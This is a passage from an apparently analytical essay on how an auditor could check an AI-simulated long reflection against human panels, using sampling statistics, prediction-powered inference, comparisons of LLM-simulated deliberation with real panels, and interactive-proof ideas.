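The invented developer's claim is harder still to test because it concerns the level of support as well as which side won. The developer claims that simulated support is within 15 percentage points of average support among human panels in nine sub-debates out of ten. Suppose people divide evenly on a proposal and the simulated figure is exactly right. If members vote independently, a panel of twelve will still differ from that figure by two votes or more, which is outside the margin, 39 per cent of the time. Establishing average support to within 5 points would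 take about 30 panels per sub-debate, so 300 panels would cover only ten sub-debates. Even if all ten fell within the 15-point margin, the failure rate could still be 26 per cent. Supporting "nine out of ten" would take at least 29 sub-debates, all within the margin, and nearly 900 panels.

A consistent lean is easier to find than scattered errors. The auditor can average the gaps between simulated and human support over all 300 panels, keeping the plus and minus signs, so that chance differences tend to cancel. A lean of 3 points in every sub-debate would probably show up. Detecting a 1-point lean would take about 2,600 panels, or about 1,300 if the auditor also re-ran the simulation of each sampled sub-debate many times to average out the simulator's randomness.

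All these figures assume a known noise ceiling, but the auditor has to measure it by giving some sub-debates to two panels each. Using all 300 panels this way would produce 150 pairs and measure the disagreement rate to within about 6 points, an uncertainty as large as the excess the audit is meant to detect.

A simulator can also agree with human panels too often. If every question were equally lopsided and human panels disagreed with one another 15 per cent of the time, a simulator that always returned the more likely result would disagree with them only 8 per cent of the time. It would beat the noise ceiling because it left out the variation found in real groups. Leaving out that variation is a fault when the developer's claim concerns a probability, and the simulated rooms of Jang and colleagues showed signs of it.

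### How far repeated human deliberations agree

The assumed rate of 15 per cent may be optimistic. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened the same online juries on similar cases, changing members' pseudonyms so that nobody realised the group had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and that groups matched their earlier decisions about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent for "groups" formed by adding up individual votes without discussion.

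This is not quite the rate an auditor needs, because an audit would put an identical case to new jurors. The new jurors would add variation, while the identical case would remove some. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the juries' consistency to group polarisation, in which discussion hardens whatever majority existed at the start. A jury of different people might start with the opposite majority and harden that.

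Chance can easily produce such differences. Suppose a proposal needs seven votes out of twelve and 60 per cent of the population supports it. Before anyone had spoken, a randomly chosen panel would pass it 67 per cent of the time, and two panels would disagree 45 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent support, they would disagree only 4 per cent of the time. The noise ceiling therefore depends heavily on the question, and the auditor should estimate it separately for close and lopsided sub-debates. The close ones are most likely to determine the course of a simulated history, and human panels provide the weakest check on them.

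How well panels agree also depends on the form of the answer. In experiments with more than 600 mock juries on punitive damages (money a court awards to punish a defendant), juries tended to agree about how badly the defendant had behaved, but their dollar awards were erratic. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, found that discussion made the awards even less predictable. It also raised them, because arguments for a higher award persuaded people more easily than arguments for a lower one. When people rated the deserved punishment on a fixed scale, discussion pushed high ratings higher and low ratings lower. An auditor should expect reasonable agreement when a sub-debate ends in a vote or a rating, and much less when it ends in an open-ended number, such as how many years a trial of AI government should last.

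The most encouraging evidence comes from deliberative polls run for eight Texas utilities. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Listening to Customers* reports that customers changed their opinions substantially between the first survey and the second. Virtus Energy Research Associates' *What Texans want from their electric utility* calls the trends across the eight polls "strikingly consistent", although the utilities served different parts of the state. According to the Texas Tribune (2013), the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose by an average of 32 points, from 52 to 84 per cent.

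These polls were much larger than the auditor's panels. About 250 people attended the first one, and the organisers counted individual answers to a questionnaire instead of asking for a group decision. With 250 people, chance moves a percentage by about 3 points, compared with about 14 for a panel of twelve. The agreement in Texas shows that informed opinion can move in the same direction in separate large samples, but the small groups inside each poll may still have disagreed a great deal. The shared format may also have moved opinion the same way in all eight polls.

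Roberts and Escobar (2015), in *Involving communities in deliberation*, studied three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, each in a different part of Scotland. The juries are closer in scale to the auditor's panels, but they give only three pairs to compare, and differences between them could come from local circumstances as easily as from chance. To measure the noise ceiling, an auditor should draw both panels in a pair from the same population.

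### Correcting many simulated results with a few human ones

The auditor has few human results and many simulated ones, and wants to use the simulated results without having to trust them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) provides a method that makes no assumption about how good the predictions are. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of the 200,000 sub-debates in which a human panel would back the proposal. Simulated groups backed it in 64 per cent of them. In the 300 sampled sub-debates, simulated groups backed it 189 times (63 per cent) and human panels 171 times (57 per cent). The simulated rate is 6 points higher than the human rate in the sample, so the auditor subtracts 6 points from the overall 64 per cent to get a corrected estimate of 58 per cent.

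In general, let f be a simulated result and Y the human result for the same sub-debate, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The estimate is

(average of f over all sub-debates) + (average of Y − f over the sampled ones)

Any bias in the simulator enters the first term, and the second term subtracts it on average. The estimate is more precise when the differences Y − f vary less. If the simulator and the panels disagreed in 46 of the 300 cases, the corrected figure would be accurate to about 4.4 points either way, compared with 5.6 points for the panels alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 490 panels.

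A poor simulator could make this simple version less precise than using the panels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, and chooses it from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and λ = 0 uses only the panel results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased, and that a suitable λ keeps it at least as precise as an estimate from the human results alone.

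The gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The predictions were worth at most 1,275 more human decisions, an improvement of about 13 per cent. Another study found gains of up to 14 per cent on two large social surveys. Better models may help, but people give different answers to the same question on different days, and no model can predict that variation. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure a model's bias still needs the model. The model may still be worth having for this auditor, since a 13 per cent gain on 300 panels would save about $8 million.

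The correction is needed even if the simulator usually agrees with people. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment with labels that were 90 per cent accurate but whose errors were related to the quantity under study. When the researchers analysed those labels without correcting them, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 40 per cent of the time. A simulator could likewise agree with people on nearly everything but make most of its mistakes in debates about the moral status of AI.

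The correction depends on three conditions, and a simulated reflection easily meets only two of them. First, the sampled sub-debates must represent the rest, which a lottery ensures as long as the auditor weights a stratified draw correctly. Second, the simulator must be independent of the data used to correct it, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states, so the developer must not train it on the panels' answers before the auditor uses them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a variant for cases where the same human answers have to be used for both training and correction.

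The third condition is that the inputs are real. A typical application has real inputs, such as satellite images, and lacks only some of the corresponding measurements. *PERRY* (2025), on evaluating decision policies, explains that researchers need a different method when they have to generate the inputs as well as the outcomes. In the invented run, the simulator wrote the packet for year 240. The corrected figure of 58 per cent therefore estimates how human panels would respond to the packets in the record. Real people would have written different packets over those 240 years, and adding more panels that work from the simulated packets cannot correct for that. An average also does not show which results are wrong.

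### Briefing people for a century they have not lived through

Most of the sampled sub-debates would come from a future that the panel has not lived through. Twelve people from 1825 on a panel about same-sex marriage today could all understand a fair summary of two centuries of law, medicine and argument, but they would still lack the experience of growing up among people who took those changes for granted. A panel in 2030 that replaces the participants of simulated year 240 faces the same difficulty, with the added problem that the history in its summary never happened.

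The easiest response is to give the panel a briefing pack containing the sub-debate's packet and an account of the simulated society, perhaps with a few days of access to experts. The panel can then test whether people reason from the stated premises as the personas did, but not whether people would have come to hold those premises. The simulator has also written most of what the panel knows about the period. The auditor must also decide what to ask. Panelists asked what they would decide themselves may apply the values of 2030, while those asked what the simulated people would decide become a second simulator, probably a worse one.

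Disagreement is then hard to interpret, since either the simulator or the briefing may have failed. Agreement is also ambiguous. If panels match the simulator as often on debates from year 240 as on those from year 5, the briefing may have worked very well, or the personas of year 240 may still think like people of the 2020s despite their new biographies. The second explanation is a serious possibility because, as Leike noted, people who change their minds are difficult to simulate.

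Longer panels would let people acquire some of the history by taking part in it. A panel could begin with the first packets, work through a chain of sub-debates over several months, and write its own summaries along the way. Of these methods, only this one tests whether people would have produced similar premises. But if each chain costs thirty times as much as an ordinary panel, the budget covers ten chains instead of 300 panels, which is far too few for the statistics above. A few months is also very short compared with two centuries, and people who can spare that much time are unlikely to be typical.

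The auditor could avoid most of the problem by sampling only sub-debates that today's people can enter without much preparation. About 6,700 of the sub-debates take place in the first simulated decade, when participants would share most of the panel's assumptions. Others are self-contained whatever their date, such as a discussion of whether a particular argument about consciousness is consistent. Panel results on these two groups are much easier to interpret, but they cover less. If 60,000 sub-debates qualified, 300 panels that found no fault would limit the unfaithful ones among them to about 600, but would provide no limit for the other 140,000, which would include the debates that depend most on how society had changed. The auditor also has to define "self-contained" before seeing any results, or the developer will be tempted to classify every embarrassing failure as a debate that needed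 more history.

Most of the money seems best spent on sampling early, self-contained sub-debates, because a failure there is clear evidence against the simulator. A smaller number of briefed panels could take later sub-debates, with their results reported separately as a test of reasoning from given premises. The auditor can also test how well briefing substitutes for experience among people living today, by giving a panel of city residents a pack about life beside a wind farm and comparing its decision with that of a panel of people who live beside one. If the pack cannot make up for that difference in experience, nobody should rely on one to make up for a difference of 200 years.

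### Whose panels count

Different people reach different results, so the choice of panel members affects whether the simulator passes. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system that models individual annotators and lets a user decide who sits on a simulated jury, for example to give more seats to the people most often targeted by online abuse. In a field evaluation, practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14 per cent of the classifications. Those juries judged online comments and did not deliberate, so the figure may not apply to panels judging sub-debates. If it did, the choice of members would matter about as much as the 15 per cent of disagreement that the auditor attributes to chance.

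The developer's claim refers to the human population of 1 January 2030, so the panels should be drawn from the whole world. Of the 3,600 seats on 300 panels, a country with 1 per cent of the world's people would fill about 36. Panels made up only of citizens of the country whose government hired the auditor would test a different claim, though that government may prefer them. Worldwide panels would need interpreters. Dividing the panels by language would avoid that need, but it would prevent the exchange between cultures that MacAskill hoped a long reflection would encourage.

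The auditor must also decide whether panels should match the simulated groups. If a sub-debate had twelve personas with stated backgrounds, the auditor could recruit twelve people with similar ones. This gives the cleanest comparison, but it doesn't test the developer's choice of who took part. A panel drawn by lottery tests that choice and the simulation together, so the auditor can't tell which one caused a mismatch. Running both kinds of panel on some of the same sub-debates would separate the two, but would double the cost of checking those sub-debates.

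Even with a fair lottery, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will have no member on 54 per cent of panels of twelve, and will hardly ever form a majority. Abramson (2014), in *Second-Order Diversity Revisited*, examines the legal scholar Heather Gerken's defence of a system in which differently composed juries reach different verdicts in similar cases. A system in which minorities sometimes control a decision can bring out conclusions that representative panels would always outvote, though most people regard the variation in verdicts as a defect. For a sub-debate on people who refuse to live under AI successors, the auditor could convene one panel by lottery and another made up mostly of likely refusers. If the two panels differ, a single figure for "what humans would decide" hides the disagreement that the sub-debate was about.

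Recruitment also skews the panels, because many people will decline an invitation to spend several days on moral philosophy. Hullman and colleagues describe a way to adjust for unrepresentative volunteers by combining a model of who takes part with a model of how they answer. The adjustment remains valid if either model is correct. Making it easier to take part would also help. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether online groups with an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of face-to-face deliberative polls. An auditor who used such a moderator would need one unrelated to the developer's model, because if both steered discussions in the same way, the human panels would resemble the simulated ones.

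None of these methods can provide a representative panel for simulated year 240, because the people entitled to sit on it do not exist. The only description of them is the set of personas the developer's software generated.

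## What comparisons with real deliberations have found

Researchers can also simulate deliberations that real people have held and check whether the simulated groups reach the same outcomes. Three studies from 2026 did this, using a South Korean decision about nuclear power, a gathering of American voters and a logic puzzle. The simulations failed in a different way in each study.

### The wrong majority

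In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before giving it any information, again after presentations and study materials, and a third time after three days of discussion. They later released the individual answers to the first survey. Jang and colleagues used those answers to build 498 agents, each with a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The researchers ran all 498 agents on each of six language models.

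The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming among those who chose a side. In the sealed monologue, each agent went through the same three rounds but saw only its own earlier turns.

| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
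| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel favoured resuming at every stage, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting. With about 470 people in the panel, chance would move its figure by two or three points, far too little to explain gaps of 10 to 29 points.

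After the reading stage, halfway through, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were within 4 points of the panel, but they had started much too high and kept falling. An auditor who compared only that stage would have passed both. The invented developer's claim allows simulated support to differ from human support by 15 points, which doesn't rule out a reversed majority. Three of the six models finished within that margin of the final human results, one of them exactly on it, and all three had reversed the majority. An auditor should count reversed majorities separately from errors in the level of support.

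The comparison was not entirely fair to the models. The real session had expert presentations, moderators and time for questions, whereas the agents had three rounds of a few sentences each. Each agent's profile contained only five facts about a person, and Jang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. Opinion on the panel also shifted more than its steady percentage suggests, because that figure excludes undecided members, who fell from 36 to 3 per cent of the panel. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent.

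Some of the error was present before the personas began deliberating. In a separate test with 640 Korean personas and eight policy questions, Jang and colleagues found an average gap of 29 points between personas and real survey respondents in the same demographic groups. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group more in favour than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. The personas were also too alike. On three of the questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46 or 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people matched in the same way.

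The agents built from real Shin-Kori records did better on direction (putting groups in the right order), with 17 to 21 correct out of 21, possibly because the records included party. Their estimates of how many people in each group held a view were still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

### Opinions that move the wrong way, or too far

America in One Room brought 526 registered voters together in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They answered the same survey before and after reading balanced briefings, talking in moderated groups and hearing competing experts. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave the briefings to AI personas, each based on 13 recorded characteristics of one voter, and compared how far the personas' and voters' answers moved. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 usable questions as all 526 personas. Gemini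 2.0 Flash answered only 20 questions as the same personas, and three other models each answered 20 questions as 100 personas.

Five questions, such as whether "those people" don't know enough, measured hostility toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the real voters, hostility fell by 0.21 points. In GPT-5.1's answers it rose by 0.50 points, with increases for Democratic, Republican and independent personas. It fell by 1.04 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.36 with Gemini and 1.42 with Llama 3.3 70B, or five to seven times the human change. With DeepSeek V3 it changed by only 0.02 points, but the human change is so small that the difference between DeepSeek and the voters is not statistically clear.

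These errors depended on the subject. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to the voters on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of 47 policy questions. That contrast is based on very few questions and is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran. A follow-up experiment provides better evidence that the subject matters. When the questions named the parties, GPT-5.1's personas became more critical of the other party by 0.24 points and less critical of their own by 1.09. Gemini's became less critical of the other party by 0.34 and more critical of their own by 0.42. Wali and Tayyab suggest that each model relies on a stereotype of how partisans behave, a tendency they call self-sycophancy, but they accept that answers alone cannot establish the mechanism.

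Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with encyclopaedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Relative to these articles, the political briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 in Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers the difference between the two models. The irrelevant articles apparently reduced hostility among simulated partisans more than three times as much as the whole event did among real ones, so before-and-after comparisons in general can mislead. To measure a packet's effect on the personas, an auditor should subtract the effect of an irrelevant packet of the same length.

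The main weakness of the study is that the voters discussed the issues, while the personas only read about them. When Wali and Tayyab added other agents' responses, GPT-5.1's reversals fell from four questions to one, but Gemini's overshoot rose from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. The study also covers a single American event, with models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better on the same test, although several of the models that got the Korean majority wrong were from 2026.

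### Groups that agree too often

The third study used a question with a correct answer. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, and few people find it alone. The existing DeliData collection records 500 groups discussing the puzzle by text chat, along with each person's answer before and after the discussion.

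In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) set aside 100 of these human groups, preregistered the analysis, and then replayed each group's discussion with one agent per participant. Each agent started with the answer its participant had given before the discussion, because otherwise the models would have solved the puzzle and the replay would have measured their skill at logic. Shao ran a DeepSeek model in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode that works through a problem at length before answering.

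The share of human groups that reached full agreement depends on how one counts the participants who never posted a message, about a fifth of the total. It is 24 per cent if a silent member's last recorded choice counts as a final answer, and 57 per cent if only the people who posted count. Agents almost never stayed silent, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51.1 per cent reached full agreement, compared with 85.2 per cent of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode.

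Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which would normally be suspicious, but the preregistered comparison gave even larger gaps. A third comparison, based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave gaps of 34 and 44 points, almost the same as in the 45 groups.

The agreement had little to do with being right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle and kept the logic the same, 98.7 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but the share agreeing on a wrong answer rose from 12 per cent to 74 per cent. This rules out treating unanimity among agents as a sign that they have found the answer. It does not prove that the model had memorised the famous version, because the reworded rule is less natural and may simply be harder.

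Simulated groups may not always agree too much. In a second, smaller test, Shao used agents to replay five classroom groups, 20 people in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents converged less than the students and held on to their opinions more firmly. Five groups are far too few to establish anything, but a moral reflection is more like that discussion than like a card puzzle, and an auditor has no good reason to assume that simulated groups will agree too much or too little.

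### Controls an auditor should copy

The sealed monologue is the most useful control in these studies because it shows whether discussion changed the result. In the Shin-Kori replay, the simulated groups finished within 9 points of the same agents talking to themselves. Jang and colleagues found much the same on their other policy questions. Agents changed sides in 41 to 50 per cent of seats in the debates and 39 to 44 per cent in the monologues, and for five of the six models the average result differed between the two by less than half an agent in a room of six. Peers had a small effect on individual rooms, but it mostly cancelled out across rooms.

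Shao's version of the control gave a more mixed result. Hiding the other agents' messages cut full agreement from 87 to 31 per cent in chat mode, but only from 100 to 91 per cent in reasoning mode. Whether simulated participants influence one another evidently depends on the model and the task, so an auditor has to run this control on the simulator being audited. Sealed versions of the 300 sampled sub-debates would cost about as much as ordinary re-runs, and much less than the human panels.

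However, a match between simulated debate and simulated monologue does not by itself show that the simulator is faulty, because real people might also reach the same view with or without discussion. The Korean panel's percentage hardly changed during its three days of discussion, and Jang and colleagues had no comparison group of citizens who studied the materials without talking. An auditor could add one by recruiting extra people to study the same materials for the same amount of time, without talking to each other. If discussion changes the human results but not the simulated ones, the simulator is clearly failing to reproduce the effect of discussion.

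Relabelling the source of an argument tests how much weight the agents give to one another. Jang and colleagues showed each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 18 per cent of agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert, 75 per cent when it had no label and 93 per cent when it was attributed to the agent itself. All six models gave less weight to a fellow participant's argument than to an unlabelled one. There is no human figure for comparison. If personas in a long simulation discount one another and follow unlabelled text, the summaries in the packet could settle a sub-debate before it starts.

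The wording of the agents' instructions can matter as much as anything the agents say to each other. When Jang and colleagues left an agent's starting position unstated, 40 to 50 per cent of agents changed sides over three rounds. When they added one line reminding each agent of its position, between 0 and 27 per cent did, depending on the model and on how they had assigned the positions. A developer could therefore influence how often agents change sides by editing a single sentence, and nobody reading the debates would notice. Since the committed record contains the instructions, the auditor can vary such lines in re-runs and check whether the results change.

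All six models answered correctly when Jang and colleagues asked them directly what the Shin-Kori panel had recommended, so in the replay they might have been repeating a result they had read about. To test this, the researchers ran the replay again with an invented name for the plant. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's share in favour of resuming construction fell from 45.0 to 18.7 per cent. Jang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the outcome does not explain the mismatch, which seems right. But the drop also suggests that the real name had brought some models closer to the panel's result than they would come on an unfamiliar question. Most questions in a simulated future would be unfamiliar, so an auditor should disguise any sampled topic that has a well-known history.

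Finally, the auditor needs to match participation between human and simulated panels. In a human panel of twelve, two or three people may say almost nothing, while all twelve simulated personas speak in every round. If the scoring rule counts silent members' original votes as their final ones, human panels will look more divided than simulated ones for reasons unrelated to how anyone argues. Shao recommends reporting how many members stayed silent and scoring both kinds of panel on a comparable basis. The published comparison rule should also specify how to score silent members, because in Shao's data that choice more than doubled the rate of human agreement.

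### Why a well-argued transcript is no evidence of fidelity

Readers of the transcripts from these experiments would probably find them convincing. Jang and colleagues had two models from other developers score the debates for how well speakers justified their claims, appealed to the common good, showed respect and responded to earlier points. The agents were courteous, responded to one another's arguments more as the rounds went on, and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave.

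The same scores show that none of this helps, because a transcript can look most open-minded where no argument had any effect. Sealed monologues, in which no agent had heard any other, averaged 2.15 out of 3 for justification, while the debates averaged 1.95. In some rooms, the reminder of a starting position, or an opening speech in its favour, had stopped every agent from changing its mind. Those rooms scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, against 1.25 in rooms where 47 per cent of agents changed sides, and their agents were more likely to give reasons on both sides of the question.

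The scores are rough. Two of the researchers scored a sample of the turns themselves and agreed only weakly about justification, with a weighted kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates a far higher mark for justification than either outside model did. Even better scoring would not show whether a simulated debate reaches the same result as a human one. Developers train language models to produce text that resembles what people write, so the debate should seem lifelike either way. Hullman and colleagues describe several studies that treat readers' failure to tell simulated text from real text as support for a simulation, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from that failure about how real people would have voted.

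Jang and colleagues think the transcripts are better used as a source of arguments for people to consider. An auditor could show human panels the best arguments from the simulated groups and see whether the panels had missed any of them. Even this use is untested, since the available surveys record opinions but not the reasons for them.

### Results that favour simulation

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence on group decisions. Its data came from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, the members criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in the participants' place and tested them on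 330 discussions involving 462 people whose words were not in the training data.

The paper's standard for success is sensible. A digital representative has to produce outcomes worth as much to the participants as those the real person would have produced, but it need not reproduce the person's words. The measure takes the worst case over the decision procedures and preferences under consideration. Untrained models did badly by this standard. With trained models, the revised statements scored almost as well as the originals, even when the models replaced every member of the group.

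The achievement is real but narrow. People still wrote the opinions that began each discussion, and the models supplied only the second step. No participant read the revised statements, and another model estimated how much the participants would like them. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, which makes a bland substitute for a participant look better than it is. In one example, a participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people away. The smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft, while the larger one expressed the participant's worry. Jarrett and colleagues call for tests in which people judge their own representatives, and don't propose the system as a replacement for human decisions.

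Evidence about individuals is stronger. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and asked a model to predict their answers to a large social survey. In the current version of the work, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model got 60.4 per cent of answers right when it had only demographic facts, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. It got 69.4 per cent right with the interview, and 72.8 per cent with the interview and other survey answers. When the participants were asked again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers, which sets a noise ceiling for individuals. The interview and other survey answers together therefore close most of the gap between the demographic predictions and that ceiling.

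Rich material also made the simulated population's answers more varied, raising their spread from 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread. But simulated people still responded too strongly to experiments, with effects typically about five times the human size. Interviews also did not improve predictions of choices in games played for money.

Adding detail to a persona does not always help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added education, decision style and background to personas that began with only age and sex. The internal representations of different personas grew more alike, by nearly 60 per cent in one model, and in marketing tasks the simple personas predicted behaviour better than the elaborate ones. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding, because they used what real people had said about their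 lives, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined attributes from a list. In Park and colleagues' study, even a short self-description written by the participant did no better than demographic facts, which is discouraging for proposals, such as Leike's, that rely on a page or two about each person. But a random fifth of the interview, about 1,300 words, was enough to reach 67.1 per cent.

Simulations of some other population surveys have also been more accurate than the Korean one. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3 per cent of cases, against 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. The questions came from survey families included in the system's training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language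 models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Together, these results support using simulation to predict what particular, well-documented people think now. A developer could apply that to the first sub-debates of a reflection by interviewing the people whose personas take part, but not to later decades, where there is nobody to interview.

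### From hours to centuries

All of these tests were short. The British participants spent about an hour on three questions, the typical card discussion had about 25 messages, and the Korean panel's final session lasted three days. None of the groups had to live with its decision, raise children under it or pass it on to people who disagreed.

Failures in short simulations are better evidence about long ones than successes are. If a simulator misjudges the effect of three days of discussion, there is no reason to trust it over 300 years. The simulated rooms in Korea converged from different starting points, but usually not on the real population's view. This counts against the argument that early mistakes would disappear if long reflection leads to the same conclusion from any starting point. Even passing every short test would not show that a simulator can predict changes that take a generation.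 Hullman and colleagues criticize such extrapolation, including in proposals to simulate past or future attitudes.

For a longer test, a researcher could train a model only on text from before 1830, have it simulate several decades of argument about slavery, and compare the outcome with what happened. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) traces how the moral tone of writing about topics such as slavery and democracy changed between 1800 and 2000, and could supply part of the record for comparison.

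Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model trained on older text can anticipate how moral opinion later changed. The closest work, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), measures how well people today understand such a model. The paper used a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930 and collected its moral verdicts on situations drawn from later opinion surveys. Human participants then tried to predict those verdicts.

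Asking an ordinary model to play people of the past is easier but less reliable, because its answers may reflect present-day assumptions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that after further training on old texts, a model's prose could fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period writing. Training a new model from scratch on old text reduces the risk but does not remove it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that later facts got through despite extensive filtering, in some cases through descriptive data attached to the texts. It warns that later social values may have got through too, and that these are harder to find because someone has to elicit and judge particular answers. Leaked values are the worst kind of leak in a test of moral forecasting, because a model that had absorbed the modern view of slavery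 would appear to have foreseen abolition.

Even with a clean model, the researcher would have only one recorded history to compare it with, and a faithful simulator would sometimes get that history wrong by chance, so the test would need many questions. On 20 unrelated questions with two possible directions each, random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. But moral questions are related, and views on many of them moved in a similar direction over the past two centuries, so a simulator that always predicted more tolerance might score well without simulating any argument. The set would have to include questions on which opinion stayed the same or reversed, and someone other than the developer should choose the questions.

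## When sampled checks say something about the final verdict

Suppose the panels lead the auditor to conclude that 99 per cent of sub-debates end as human groups would end them. Whether this supports the verdict depends on how the verdict is derived from the sub-debates. If it depends on a chain of 300 successive steps, one for each simulated year, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is faithful is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the verdict only reports whether most of the 200,000 sub-debates favoured a handover, and 64 per cent did, a 1 per cent error rate affects 2,000 results. Even if all of those errors favoured a handover, correcting them would only lower the share to 63 per cent. Reversing the verdict would require changing 28,000 results.

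An error in a chain does not always make the final verdict wrong either. If each error sends history the wrong way and only a second error can bring it back, the verdict after 300 steps would be right about half the time. If instead each later step has a 20 per cent chance of returning history to the course real people would have taken, the verdict would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The panels would report 99 per cent in all these cases, because each panel sees only one sub-debate and its packet.

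If the auditor knew which 300 steps formed the chain, 300 perfect panels could check every one. But real panels would contradict some faithful steps by chance, and the auditor could not tell those contradictions from actual errors.

### Proofs for a verifier who cannot repeat the work

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions that depend on private coin flips, then accepts or rejects.

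In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to her, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers she can be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

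Such a proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince her of a false one except with some small probability. In the ball example, that probability is one in a million.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover can convince a verifier of the result of any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if the verifier would take far too long to repeat it. The method translates the computation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose a false claim.

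### Why human judgment has to be an oracle

The translation requires a full description of every step, which nobody can give for a panel's deliberation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore models human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that the prover and verifier can consult but not inspect. The polynomial method fails here because it needs values at points that don't correspond to any question a panel could be asked.

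A proof method relativises if it works with any oracle, and the method behind IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, 2026) cites Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser's discovery of an oracle for which interactive proofs fail even on some claims that a problem has no solution, such as the claim that no timetable avoids every clash. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) notes that the same failure occurs with an oracle whose answers are random.

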